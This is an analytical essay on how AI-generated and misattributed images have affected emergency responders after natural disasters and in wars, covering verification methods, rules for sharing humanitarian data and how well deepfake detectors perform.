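Accounts differ on whether the picture fooled anyone at Network Rail. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the company mistook the image for a real one. The rail minister, Lord Hendy, said in a written answer to Parliament, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), that Network Rail had treated the picture like any unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public. Under its protocols, response teams slow or stop trains and send someone to look, while other staff check the report against CCTV, sensors on the structure and what drivers have seen.

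Hendy was defending a public body, but his account is plausible. So soon after a real earthquake, a controller at a desk could not rule out damage to the bridge, and running a train over a broken bridge would be catastrophic. If he is right, a hoax phone call would also have stopped the trains. AI made it easy for someone with no photo-editing skill to create a convincing hoax.

People, not an AI triage tool, acted on the image. Such a tool might not have helped, because it could have matched a convincing fake to the real bridge and ranked the damage as urgent.

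### Did fake images hamper relief after Helene?

After Hurricane Helene flooded western North Carolina in late September 2024, a fabricated image of a crying girl clutching a puppy in a boat became one of the best-known pictures of the disaster. Huo (2024), in *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season*, reports that some posts of it on X drew millions of views. The boat's colour and shape differed between two versions of the image, and the girl had an extra finger in one. Other fakes showed Donald Trump wading through floodwater and a man with six fingers and three nostrils rescuing a dog.

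The claim that such images hampered relief became firmer as it passed from one publication to the next. Forbes' *How Hurricane Helene Deepfakes Flooding Social Media Hurt Real People* (2024), by a forensics specialist, warned that they "can complicate disaster response efforts". The Express Tribune's *Deepfake images of Hurricane Helene disrupt relief efforts, fuels misinformation* (2024), which repeats much of the Forbes article, said they were "hampering critical disaster response efforts" in places such as Asheville. The AI Incident Database's *Purportedly AI-Generated Images Reportedly Spread Misinformation During Hurricane Helene Response* lists both articles as sources and describes the images as reportedly hindering the response. None of the three identifies a crew that went to the wrong place or an agency that changed its plans.

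The Atlantic's *The Fog of Disaster Is Getting Worse* (2024) explains how fake pictures could divert responders. Most emergency agencies use local media and residents' posts to work out where help is needed, so false posts make that harder. This is a reasonable argument about risk, but the article gives no example of a fake picture diverting anyone during Hurricane Helene.

There is better evidence that rumours in general took up officials' time. In New Lines Magazine's *How Hurricane Helene Spawned a Storm of Disinformation*, Chuck Edwards, the congressman for the flooded district, complains that falsehoods had diverted local, state and federal resources from recovery to "refuting hearsay". CBS News' *Beware the "street shark" and other common hurricane rumors and misinformation* reports that first responders, officials and charities also had to spend time debunking false claims after Helene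 and Hurricane Milton. Officials told CBS that falsehoods could stop people from evacuating or seeking help. But many of the rumours concerned FEMA's actions, and neither article separates the time spent on these from the time spent on pictures.

The image of the girl with the puppy was also unlikely to divert a rescue boat. It included no address, and most people who saw it could say only that she was somewhere in the flood zone, so even a dispatcher who thought it was real would not have known where to send anyone.

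### Hurricane Melissa and the Venezuelan earthquakes

In October 2025, as Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica, a video appeared to show the storm from above. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, identified it as AI-made on 29 October. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), a study of fact-checked AI content, cites it. The video could mislead viewers about what the hurricane looked like, but a view from above the storm doesn't show which roads are blocked. No published account appears to connect this video, or any other Melissa fake, with a change in the rescue effort.

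After the Venezuelan earthquakes of June 2026, false footage could do more harm because residents' reports were an important source of information on collapsed buildings. Vargas (2026), in *AI’s latest problem is deepfake disaster content for farming engagement*, describes AI-generated and recycled videos of disasters in Venezuela and China. The harm he reports is public confusion, as social media users had to separate real eyewitness footage from posts made to attract clicks. There is no documented case of a team digging at the wrong building because of one of these clips, though such a case could have gone unreported in the confusion of the first days.

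Other warnings are stronger than the evidence given for them. Viet Nam News' *Authorities warn of AI-generated misinformation amid central Vietnam floods* (2025) reports that false information was "seriously undermining" the response, and mentions AI images disrupting official communications and confusing the public. Focal News' *Fannin County Officials Warn of AI-Driven Misinformation During Catastrophic Flood Recovery* (2026) reports that officials in Georgia thought fabricated images and other AI content were complicating the recovery. It adds that false reports can divert emergency resources, but gives no example. Officials may know of cases they didn't describe to reporters, but without details, readers can't tell whether the false content sent crews on wasted journeys or only made more work for press offices.

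### The Afghan earthquake pictures in British newspapers

A false picture becomes more believable when a trusted publisher uses it. On 31 August 2025, a magnitude 6.0 earthquake struck eastern Afghanistan and killed more than 2,200 people. Copeland notes in *From AI earthquake fakes to fact-checking asylum claims* that BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, had debunked fake AI images of the aftermath by the next day.

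Five major British news organisations published images that were very likely AI-made, according to Full Fact's *‘Afghanistan earthquake’ images used by major UK media outlets* (2025). Two pictures showed ruined buildings below mountains and a moonlit sky, and one also showed small groups of people lit by what looked like fires. MailOnline, the Daily Express, the Mirror and The Sun used both and credited them to X. The Times used one without a credit. All five removed the pictures after Full Fact contacted them.

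A photo credit to X identifies the website that carried the image, but not who took it or where. Once the picture is in a newspaper, most readers will assume that a journalist has checked it. An emergency manager could make the same assumption and count the newspaper as corroboration for the post it took the picture from.

These pictures in British newspapers were unlikely to influence where rescuers went in Kunar, the worst-hit province, and nothing suggests that they did. Soch Fact Check found that another fake, an AI-generated video of a mass funeral supposedly in Kunar, had circulated earlier that year as footage of the deadly floods in Buner, Pakistan.

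### False calls for rescue

The clearest cases of false posts taking up rescuers' time in a natural disaster involve text rather than images. On the evening of 1 January 2024, hours after a major earthquake struck Japan's Noto Peninsula, a man in Saitama, near Tokyo, posted a dozen messages on X claiming that his family was trapped under a collapsed house. The Japan Times (2024) reports that he had copied an address in the city of Wajima from a map on his phone. Someone outside the region saw the posts and alerted the city government. Police went to the address and found no collapsed house and nobody injured.

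Police arrested the man in July. He admitted the allegations and said he had wanted a lot of responses. Reports of the case don't mention an image. Police could act on the post because it gave an address, and the person who passed it to the city was trying to help.

*Survey Results on Digital Utilization Trends in the 2024 Noto Peninsula Earthquake* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, draws on 57 interviews with local governments, hospitals, companies and other organisations. It reports that false rescue information led to requests for help in some of the worst-hit areas, and that rescue teams went out and found nobody in need. The ministry's summary doesn't give the number of trips or the hours lost, or show whether anyone else waited longer as a result.

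In November 2025, Malaysian volunteers helping flood victims in Hat Yai, southern Thailand, had a similar problem on WhatsApp. In The Vibes' *False alerts hinder Malaysian rescue teams in flood-hit Hatyai* (2025), Leong Beng Tat, who led one of the teams, says some of the many emergency messages they received turned out to be untrue when they checked. Some described victims in critical condition whom his crews could not find. The article doesn't mention images either.

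### When a picture did move people in 2026

In April 2026, a resident of Buena Vista County, Iowa, sent the county's emergency management coordinator, Aimee Barritt, an AI-generated photo of a tornado near Alta through Facebook Messenger. Barritt contacted the local fire chief, and the two went out to look for damage. Storm Lake Radio's *Buena Vista County Officials Urge Caution After AI Tornado Hoax* reports that no tornado had touched down.

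At about the same time, the National Weather Service phoned Barritt's office because its staff had also seen the photo. A regional news outlet had received it too. The resident, the news outlet and the weather service all had the same picture, but they could easily be mistaken for three independent sources. The county sheriff pointed to better evidence: nobody else had reported a tornado, although trained storm spotters were already in the area and a busy highway ran nearby.

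The county's rules limited the damage the photo could do. The county sounds its sirens for an official tornado warning, a storm warning with expected winds above 80 miles an hour, or when trained public-safety officials report danger they can see themselves. A resident's photo can prompt an official to look, but it can't set off the sirens.

A fake photo had a bigger effect on a search in South Korea the same month, although the search did not follow a natural disaster. A wolf named Neukgu dug its way out of a zoo in Daejeon on 8 April. Within hours, a man had circulated an AI-generated picture of it trotting through a road intersection. Koh and Kwon, in *South Korea police arrest man for posting AI photo of runaway wolf*, report that authorities urgently moved their search because of the picture. The city government and major news outlets also shared it, according to The Star's *South Korea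 arrests man for spreading AI-generated image of escaped wolf* (2026).

Police said the picture delayed the capture by as many as nine days, according to The Star's *Man nabbed for spreading AI image of escaped wolf* (2026). But the wolf was loose for only nine days in total, so a nine-day delay would mean that searchers would otherwise have caught it almost at once. The evidence that the search moved is much stronger than the evidence for the length of the delay.

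Several smaller cases, also outside natural disasters, show that a fake image can send out emergency crews. In September 2025, four fire engines in Manila responded to an AI-generated image of a burning truck and found the truck intact, according to the Daily Tribune's *Firefighters ‘duped’ by AI-generated truck blaze* (2025). The AI Incident Database lists a false fire alarm in Johannesburg in January 2026 over an AI image of a burning school. A man in Qinghai, China, used AI to make a picture of himself in the Yellow River to frighten his wife, according to the OECD's *Man Uses AI to Fake Suicide Photo, Triggers Emergency Response in Qinghai* (2026). Police launched a full search and later detained him.

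The table covers only the natural disasters and the false tornado.

| Case | False material | Documented effect on responders |
|---|---|---|
| Noto earthquake, January 2024 | Text with addresses; no image mentioned | Police and rescue teams went out and found nobody |
| Hurricane Helene, September 2024 | Fabricated images, and many rumours without images | Officials spent time refuting rumours; no known diversion by an image |
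| Afghan earthquake, August 2025 | Fabricated images and video | None known |
| Hurricane Melissa, October 2025 | Fabricated video | None known |
| Hat Yai floods, November 2025 | WhatsApp messages; no image mentioned | Volunteers spent time checking false emergencies |
| Carlisle Bridge, December 2025 | Fabricated image | Trains stopped and staff inspected the bridge |
| Alta, Iowa, April 2026 | Fabricated image | Two officials went out to look |
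| Venezuelan earthquakes, June 2026 | Fabricated and recycled video | None known |

The fakes that moved responders identified a specific place, such as a railway bridge or a street address, and reached someone whose job was to check it. The most popular fakes usually showed a scene that could have been anywhere. In November 2025, posts with an AI video and pictures of a stranded child and puppy drew more than 870,000 reactions during typhoons in the Philippines, according to VERA Files' *Viral video of stranded child, puppy amid flooding AI-generated*. The posts gave no location, so nobody could have sent a boat. These cases are few and were selected by news coverage, but they suggest that agencies should worry more about a plausible picture of a particular bridge than about the day's most popular fake.

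### Attention, money and jokes

None of the people behind these images and posts whose motives are known seems to have mainly wanted to divert rescuers. The man who posted about Wajima wanted a reaction. The creator of the wolf image told police he did it "just for fun", and the Iowa photo began as a joke among friends.

Such jokes are older than AI image generators. After the first of the 2016 Kumamoto earthquakes in Japan, a man posted a photo showing a lion on a street corner and claimed it had escaped from the city's zoo. People shared it more than 20,000 times within an hour, and many phoned the zoo, according to *Disaster and Disinformation*, a review of a book by the journalist Hori Jun. The zoo struggled to deny the story because the earthquake had knocked out its website. One person wrote that they were too frightened to evacuate. Police arrested the man three months later, but the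 case ended without charges after he apologised to the zoo in person.

Other people use disasters to earn advertising income. X shares revenue with paying subscribers, which, as Vice notes, encourages them to post inflammatory material. X's rules make false claims ineligible for payment, but a post may collect millions of views before anyone checks it. Hori estimates that a few million views earn about ¥10,000. People in Japan call the accounts that chase this money "impression zombies". After the Noto earthquake, many accounts copied rescue requests, apparently for views, and researchers estimated that about 90% of the users who did so didn't normally use Japanese. Even when a copied request is true, it can make the number of trapped people seem higher than it is.

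Facebook pages earn money from shares and comments in much the same way. AccuWeather's *Helene Hoaxes* reports that pages spreading AI pictures of the hurricane's victims profited from them, and that almost none gave the money to charity. Some people use the pictures to solicit donations fraudulently, and for that purpose a picture of a sad child is more useful than an accurate address. An Oklahoma news anchor warned viewers that some of the Helene images led to illegitimate fundraising sites. Audacy's *AI 'deepfakes' of Hurricane Helene victims circulate on social media* reports that the Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation, also warned about fake storm-relief images.

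People who share an image for political reasons may not care whether it is real. 404 Media's *Hurricane Helene and the ‘Fuck It’ Era of AI-Generated Slop* describes people who knew the image of the girl with the puppy was AI-generated but still shared it to criticise the government's response, so telling them it was fake would not have stopped them.

These motives help explain why the documented diversions are scattered and fairly small. People who want clicks or donations gain little from sending a fire engine to a particular street. Someone trying to draw rescuers away from an area would choose a believable location and perhaps post several matching pictures, which would be much harder to deal with. There is no record of such an attempt using images in a natural disaster, but in a war one side may gain from misdirecting the other's responders.

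### Old footage needs no AI

People can pass off a video of an earlier flood as new by changing its caption. Because the footage is real, it lacks the unnatural motion and malformed hands that can give away an AI-generated video. After the Noto earthquake, users on X posted footage of Japan's 2011 tsunami as if it showed waves breaking over the sea wall in Ishikawa that day. The Asia Business Daily's *Artificial Earthquake Caused by the US* quotes a warning from NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, that some fake tsunami videos had passed a million views. Vice found that another popular video, supposedly of the Noto earthquake, came from an earthquake in Turkey.

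AI has added to this supply without replacing it. After flash floods struck the border between Nepal and China on 26 August 2026, Facebook users posted both AI-generated images and real clips of floods in other countries. *Fake flood footage inundates social media after Nepal disaster* (Nicholas, 2026) had debunked examples of both by the next day.

Generating a new image is now nearly as easy as finding an old one. Hori interviewed a man who had made a convincing picture of flooded homes after a typhoon hit Shizuoka in 2022. He had no special knowledge of floods and needed only about a minute. AI, unlike an old clip, also lets a hoaxer show damage to a particular place that has never been damaged, such as Carlisle Bridge after that week's earthquake.

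### How often false images reach responders

The best figures on false reports come from the *2024 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2024), and they concern text rather than images. A government research institute ran D-SUMM, an AI system that collected disaster reports from a 10% sample of Japanese posts on X and grouped them by municipality. In the first 24 hours after the Noto earthquake, the institute found 1,091 reports seeking rescue and estimated that 104 of them (9.5%) were false. After the Kumamoto earthquake eight years earlier, it found 573 such reports and judged one to be false.

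The increase is large, but the count of 104 is rough. The institute looked for signs such as addresses that don't exist and text that matched known hoaxes, without sending anyone to check. The man in Saitama had copied a real address, so an address check alone would not have caught his posts. Some genuine requests may also have been counted as false because of a mistyped address.

D-SUMM also found contradictory reports for 254 of the 1,091 rescue requests. The institute judged 104 posts false, so hiding every contradicted post would have hidden at least 150 that it had not judged false. Some of those may have come from people who needed help.

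X gave the ministry a much higher number, about 21,000 posts with false or misleading information related to rescue requests. The institute's count of 104, from a 10% sample, scales up to only about 1,040. The two figures may cover different periods, and X may have counted posts that repeated or discussed a false request. Neither figure measures how many posts reached a police station or fire crew.

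The available numbers on images mostly measure what fact-checkers examined or what the public reacted to. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* analyses 112 pieces of content on all subjects, 66 of them videos and 46 images. Fact-checkers choose items that are popular or harmful enough to be worth an article, so the collection can't show how common fakes are in a disaster.

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) measures attention to posts containing misinformation, again on all subjects. It totals each post's reposts, likes and replies, and counts the top 1% each month as viral. It then divides AI-generated content's share of the viral posts by its share of all these posts. This ratio averaged 1.56 for images and 1.25 for videos. If AI images made up 10% of the misinformation posts with images, for example, they would make up about 15.6% of the viral ones.

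But the number of people who see a fake is a poor guide to its consequences. One fake claim in the UK study, that a Conservative MP was defecting to another party, got only around 2,000 views online but still came up at Prime Minister's Questions. The Iowa tornado photo could have sent Barritt out even if no one else had seen it except the resident who sent it.

Surveys of residents have the same limit. In the Noto survey of 1,092 people, 51.9% said they had seen uncertain information about the earthquake on social media. About 5% of residents reported damage or inconvenience because of it, compared with 32.6% of people staying in the area temporarily. That is a serious problem for visitors deciding where to go, but the survey covered all kinds of uncertain information and questioned the public rather than rescuers.

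Nobody appears to have counted how many public images emergency agencies receive during a disaster, what share are fabricated or misattributed, and how many of those lead agencies to send a crew. News reports can't fill the gap because they cover hoaxes that end in an arrest or stopped trains, but seldom fakes that send a patrol to a dry street or that a dispatcher recognises and deletes. PhotoMappers' administrators are already responsible for keeping fakes off the map, so they could publish how many they reject. Dispatch centres could record whether an image prompted each trip and what the crew found.

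## False and disputed images in conflict zones

Most people known to have faked disaster pictures wanted attention, and any wasted trip was a side effect, but in a war someone may fake pictures to cause the wasted trip. Suppose an aid convoy is waiting to hear which of two roads into a besieged town is open. Someone posting for clicks probably doesn't know the convoy exists, but a party to the fighting may know when it leaves, which roads its drivers are considering and which accounts its planners read. That party could prepare pictures of a clear northern road days in advance, post them from several accounts an hour before departure, and add a picture of a bombed clinic on the southern road. If the convoy hesitated, it could post more.

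In a flood, several pictures that agree with one another are usually a good sign, but in a conflict zone they could agree because the same people faked them all. Nobody appears to have documented a convoy or an ambulance changing its route because of such a set, so this risk is plausible but unconfirmed. There is better evidence that people have planned and timed fake pictures in a war.

### A fake video in the middle of an air strike

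On 23 June 2025, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, which is notorious for its treatment of political prisoners. Iranian authorities said the attack killed 80 people. In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) describe how PRISONBREAK, their name for a network of more than 50 fake X accounts, posted about the attack while it was still going on. The times of the first and last strikes, which show when the attack was under way, come from Human Rights Watch.

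| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:17 | The strikes begin |
| 11:52 | A PRISONBREAK account reports an explosion at the prison |
| 12:05 | Another posts a fabricated video of the prison entrance blowing up |
| 12:06 | The first apparently genuine video of the aftermath appears on X |
| 12:09 | A third account claims to have heard the explosions |
| 12:18 | The strikes end |
| 12:36 | The network starts telling residents to go to the prison and free the inmates |

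The accounts assured people the area was safe. Almost nobody responded to these posts, apart from one with a second video that drew 46,000 views. The crowds never came, but if they had, they could have walked into damaged buildings and blocked ambulances.

The fabricated video of the entrance to Evin prison was more successful. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, shared it, and the New York Times, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD used it in their coverage and later deleted it. DW's *Viral Evin prison blast video is likely AI fake* (2025) compares the video with a 2023 photo of the entrance. In both, the same tiles are missing and the shrubs are bare, but pictures taken after the strike show the shrubs in leaf. Someone had probably used software that turns still images into video to animate the old photo. The grainy black-and-white picture looked like security-camera footage and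 made the original harder to find.

Fittarelli and colleagues think that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, most likely ran the network, but they couldn't prove it. They point to posting hours that fit a working day in the region, messages that kept pace with Israel's military campaign, and the timing of the video, which they say suggests advance knowledge of the strike. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the video appeared 48 minutes after the bombing began and software can animate an old photo in minutes. The researchers accept that a professional team might have made the video without advance notice.

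The attack was real, so confirming that Israel had hit the prison wouldn't have exposed the video as fake. It also wouldn't have tested the claim that the area was safe, which mattered most to anyone thinking of going there.

The network's accounts also faked corroboration. They claimed to have heard the explosions, and they took other people's videos of neighbourhoods chanting against the regime, cropped some of them, and implied they had filmed the videos near their own homes.

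### A satellite picture of the wrong base

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck back at US bases in the Gulf. Within days, the Tehran Times, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted two satellite images that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone destroyed it. The post received more than 950,000 views, according to DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026).

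The images actually showed a US naval base in Bahrain. The "before" image matched a Google Earth picture from February 2025, down to the positions of the vehicles. Summers found in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (2026) that the "after" image contained buildings missing from the earlier one. Google's detection tool also found an invisible watermark showing that Google's AI software had generated at least part of the "after" image.

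The fake image was easier to believe because both bases had come under attack. Al Jazeera had reported two missile strikes on Al Udeid, the base in Qatar where many users said the radar was. Real satellite images also showed damage in Bahrain, but the details of the damage differed from those in the fake.

If a missile hits a hospital's car park, a fabricated satellite image could show the surgical wing in ruins, and true reports of the missile would seem to confirm it. A relief agency might then send ambulances to a hospital further away, even though the surgical wing could still treat patients.

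Old footage also circulated with false descriptions in the same war. An Australian-based commentator posted a video of a burning tower, claiming it showed the CIA's headquarters in Dubai after an Iranian attack. Summers traced it to a 2015 fire in a block of flats in Sharjah, a neighbouring city.

### Real suffering that people refuse to believe

In early November 2026, heavy rain flooded thousands of tents in Gaza. A sand dune collapsed onto one tent and killed three children and their pregnant mother, according to UNICEF. On 14 November, an Israel-based Facebook account posted an image of film crews around children in an artificial pool of muddy water, as if journalists were staging the flood. The post carried a label identifying the image as AI content, but two days later another Facebook post described the same image as "verified as genuine and not AI".

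In *AI image attempts to cast doubt on Gaza flooding hardship*, Driver points out that a cameraman in the foreground of the image is filming two children, but his camera's screen shows a different scene. Google's detector also found a watermark from OpenAI's software. Driver doesn't connect the account that shared the image to a government or an army, but a party that restricts aid would benefit if people abroad thought nobody needed it.

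A graphic on Facebook made a similar accusation about a video of children in muddy water under a tent. According to Zazoom's *Gaza tornano come vere le immagini IA per negare le alluvioni* (2026), it alleged that a wider shot showed an inflatable pool and a man with a garden hose. Misattributed footage can add to the same suspicion. Full Fact's *Early pandemic staged funeral procession video wrongly linked to Gaza* (2026) describes a 2020 video, reportedly from Jordan, in which a "corpse" jumps up and runs away when sirens sound.

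Fakes that appear to support victims can make accusations of staged suffering more believable. Zazoom's *Questa foto notturna delle tende allagate a Gaza è stata generata* (2026) reports that a night view of flooded tents, shared as evidence of the November rains, was made with OpenAI's tools. The German website Journalistenwatch judged a single flood video shared by a left-wing politician to be AI-made and used it to accuse Palestinians of staging their suffering. Faktenfackel's *Journalistenwatch* (2026) calls that article misleading because there is good evidence of the floods. Misbar (2025) described people using AI videos of soaked children to deny the damage from Storm Byron in December 2025.

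*The Rise of AI Is Making Life Even Harder for Real People* (Novak, 2025) describes the case of Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old in Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family. Users of the social network Bluesky decided that he was an AI creation after noticing misspelt words woven into his blanket in a photo. Garbled lettering is a common sign of AI generation, but it also appears on real blankets. People kept calling Ismail fake even though he repeatedly posted proof that he existed.

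A missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, led people to make both mistakes at once. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths, estimates that the strike on 28 February killed at least 157 people, most of them children. The British MP Zarah Sultana shared a picture of people leaning over body bags as the children's funeral, but Full Fact found that it was fake. In *Image Of Bodies Wrapped In White Fabric Does NOT Show Mass Funeral*, Malashenko (2026) traced a viral funeral picture to an account that later disclosed its use of AI.

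An account supporting India's ruling party published supposed fact-checks that rejected genuine photos of the graves. Alt News matched the photos to the cemetery in Minab. DW found that a video of the attack was also genuine, though others had claimed it came from Peshawar, Pakistan.

A reviewer who has just caught three fakes from one town may be too quick to reject a fourth picture, and chatbots that call real photos fake can encourage this. Wrongly rejecting a picture matters more in a besieged town without a phone signal, where it may be the only report that gets out, than after a flood, when somebody else will probably phone about the same street.

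### Checking a picture when nobody can visit

Investigators of wartime images try to establish the place, time and source, then look for independent footage. An investigator writing in New Lines Magazine describes how three people, working separately, traced the Minab school to the same coordinates. Their agreement makes a mistake by one of them unlikely, but agreement on a location does not show that an image is genuine. Three analysts would also have agreed on the location of the Evin video, because the prison entrance in it was real.

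Fact-checkers work out when an image was taken by searching for earlier copies and comparing plants, weather and damage with dated pictures. PolitiFact found that an explosion X users had linked to the Iran war was a 2015 chemical warehouse accident in Tianjin, China. Local knowledge also helps. People doubted the Minab strike because it happened on a Saturday, when they assumed the school would be empty, but EBU Spotlight points out that Saturday is a school day in Iran.

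Checking the source means finding out who posted the picture first and whether they are who they claim to be. During the Iran war, an X account using the logo of MizarVision, a Chinese satellite-analysis company, posted a picture of smoke over a Qatari refinery. DW found that the company publishes only on two Chinese platforms and had already warned that X accounts in its name were impostors. The smoke plumes were also at almost the same stage of growth, which suggests someone had copied one plume several times.

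Independent evidence is strongest when it comes from a different kind of instrument. Full Fact notes that satellite images showed several strikes and burn marks around the Minab school. Human Rights Watch timed the Evin strikes by combining satellite images and heat readings with witness accounts and the first online posts. Someone faking all of these would have to make them agree and plant them in separate places.

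Even this doesn't establish who fired. An ambulance crew can start work without knowing that, but a court needs to know. To find out, investigators look for weapon fragments or footage of the impact. In the Minab case, supporters of Iran's former monarchy soon blamed a failed Iranian rocket. The editor's note in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) cites news reports that a US military investigation later found the United States responsible.

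The crew needs an answer quickly. A forensics expert questioned the Evin video the day after the strike, and DW published its analysis three days later. Driver's article on the Gaza film crew appeared nine days after the first post. These checks helped correct the public record, but they came too late for a crew that had to choose a road that morning.

In England, Network Rail could send staff to check Carlisle Bridge. In a conflict zone, a front line or siege can prevent such a visit, and somebody may have posted the picture to lure people into an ambush. Satellite images are the usual substitute, but governments and companies can restrict these. In March 2026, the satellite company Planet Labs delayed new images of the region by 14 days, then withheld them indefinitely at the US government's request. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the restriction covered images going back to 9 March and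 that the company expected it to last until the conflict ended.

Satellite companies had a serious reason for such limits, since an enemy could use fresh images to choose targets. But relief workers use the same images to find damaged homes and hospitals, and *Humanitarian organizations have expressed concern over Iran's restrictions on satellite imagery* describes their worry about losing access. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* calls satellite imagery one of the few widely available tools for checking strikes in places that are dangerous to reach. Europe's public Sentinel satellites offer a partial substitute. Each pixel in their ordinary images is at least ten metres wide on the ground, so the images can show a burning port but seldom a hole in a clinic's roof.

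When an internet shutdown leaves only a few people on the ground with a signal, a false picture from one of them may go unchallenged for hours. In an essay for the IFRC, two staff members of the digital rights group Access Now write that shutdowns and false information together delayed life-saving help after Libya's floods in 2023. They rely on accounts from local journalists and activists and don't measure the delay.

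### When the correct location puts people at risk

Suppose a resident of a besieged town publicly posts a photo of people queuing for water outside a school. Few viewers know which school it is, but geolocation can provide the address, and the camera angle may reveal the balcony where the resident was standing. Anyone who wants to arrest the photographer or shell the queue then knows where to go. A few geolocated photos of aid trucks could also reveal their route.

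Images can put people at risk even when their faces are blurred. The UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data warns that geospatial data "can expose affected people to risk without revealing their identities". Humanitarian organisations working in Syria have therefore agreed on what they may share and with whom. Their agreement, the *Syrian Arab Republic Information Sharing Protocol* (2025), has four levels of sensitivity.

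| Sensitivity | Examples | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Low or none | Number of attacks on schools or health facilities in each community | Anyone |
| Moderate | Lists of schools and water stations without coordinates | The wider humanitarian community |
| High | Data on which group controls an area | A small group of organisations delivering aid |
| Severe | Coordinates of schools and health facilities; locations of warehouses, air strikes and shelters for survivors of gender-based violence | One organisation at a time, after a formal request |

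Under these rules, a public map could show the number of attacks on a town's clinics but not the clinics' locations. Displaying data on a screen counts as sharing, so a public dashboard like the one PhotoMappers uses would break the rules if it placed photos at schools or strike sites. Uploading a picture of a shelter to an outside company's AI model would probably count as sharing too, because the protocol covers any digital transfer. Staff who manage the data may give it to an authority only if all the relevant partners have agreed.

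The rules don't keep every dangerous place secret. Areas with unexploded munitions are in the public category, presumably because residents need to avoid them.

Airwars publishes exact coordinates for the Minab school because it keeps a lasting record of civilian harm, which others can check only if they know the location. The world's press had already covered the strike, so the coordinates probably added little danger. Publishing them would be much riskier for a damaged school where families are still sheltering.

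The Centre for Humanitarian Data reports that, since 2021, humanitarians in 21 countries have adopted at least one of the recommended measures for handling data responsibly, most often a protocol like Syria's. That figure doesn't show how well staff follow the measures or whether anyone is safer as a result. The measures also don't bind members of the public who work out a photo's location for fun and post it on X.

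*Professional Standards for Protection Work* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2024) prohibits organisations from using a technology if they can't prevent or reduce significant harm from it. They must also show that the technology is safe and effective before using it on a large scale, and they should avoid suppliers that contribute directly to armed conflict. An aid agency choosing an AI model would therefore have to check who else buys from the developer, as well as how accurately the model locates photos.

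### Which disaster methods still work in a war

Public maps that help after a natural disaster can be dangerous in a war. The Centre for Humanitarian Data gives the example of hospital locations, which can expose patients and staff to attack in a war but would probably not be sensitive in a natural disaster. After an earthquake, a map of working hospitals helps injured people. The software behind such a map can still be useful in a war if only a few trusted people see its results, but it will work less well where bombing has flattened whole streets.

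Duplicate filters may be more useful in a war than in a flood because, besides saving reviewers' time, they could expose accounts that pass off one another's clips as their own. They wouldn't catch newly generated pictures that showed the same false scene from different angles.

An agency can still use satellite images as corroboration, but it should get them directly from the satellite operator rather than from a social media post. Residents' photos are more convincing if the agency knew the photographers before the fighting began and can ask them what is on the other side of the street.

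Stopping the trains until someone had checked the track worked at Carlisle Bridge, but that precaution is harder to copy in a conflict zone. If an aid agency halted its trucks for every picture of a blocked road, a warring party could keep food out of a town by repeatedly posting such pictures.

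## Whether fabricated images can be identified

An aid agency that can't visit a road, and can't halt its trucks for every alarming picture, has to judge whether the picture is real. It can run a detector, ask a chatbot, look for a watermark or a signed record, or search for earlier copies. Each method exposes some fakes, but a Microsoft report concluded that no single technology reliably separates AI-generated media from authentic media, according to Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026).

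### Detectors trained on traces of generation

An image generator computes every pixel, which can leave statistical patterns that a camera doesn't, such as odd regularities in fine texture or small inconsistencies between video frames. Developers train a detector to tell real pictures from generated ones by these patterns, using large numbers of both. The detector scores each new picture, and the user decides how high a score counts as fake. Detection works best on pictures that resemble the training set. A new generator may leave different patterns, and resending a picture can blur the ones the detector learned.

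Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, tested detectors on footage of crises, including natural disasters, wars and infrastructure failures. Their benchmark, RA-Bench, has 1,830 real short videos and 16,056 generated ones. To make the fakes, the team had nine video generators continue the scene from the first frame of each real clip and a written description, so a fake flood starts from a real flooded street. The team removed the sound and gave every clip the same encoding so that a detector couldn't rely on the file format.

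Seven conventional detectors had scored AUCs between 67.6% and 98.6% in earlier tests. On RA-Bench, their average AUC ranged from 43.9% to 57.3%, depending on which generator had made the fakes, where 50% is chance. When each was set to wrongly flag 5% of the real clips, the detectors caught an average of 2.8% to 7.5% of the fakes. For three of the nine generators, they flagged a smaller share of the fakes than of the real clips.

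A dispatcher can't reliably improve a detector with an AUC far below 50% by reversing its answers, because the AUC varies by generator and the dispatcher doesn't know which generator made a clip. D3 scored 24.4% on clips from the generator Runway, so reversing its answers would have given 75.6%, but it scored 58.0% on clips from another generator, LTX, where reversing them would have given 42.0%. Published rankings are also a poor guide to how detectors will perform on a new test. Of the six detectors with scores on the same earlier test, UnivFD fell from second place to last on RA-Bench, and NPR rose from last to third.

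Detection was much weaker after simulated sharing. Liang and colleagues put 150 of the real clips and their matching fakes through changes like those a video undergoes on social media. Vision-language models with extra training in spotting AI video caught 46.0% of the fakes in clean copies but only 1.4% after these changes. Conventional detectors were already near chance on clean copies, and their average AUC fell from 51.4% to 47.3%. After milder processing, the specially trained models caught 29.9% of the fakes. A dispatcher who finds a video on social media rarely has a clean copy, so scores on clean copies overstate how much a detector would help.

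Detection scores also depend on whether a clip began with a real frame. For one generator, the team made extra clips from a written description alone. The specially trained models caught 70.5% of these, but only 42.7% of the clips that began with a real frame. The conventional detectors scored higher on clips that began with a real frame, with an average AUC of 50.9%, compared with 33.4% on clips made from text. A tool that is good at spotting wholly invented floods may therefore do badly on a fake made from a photo of a real street.

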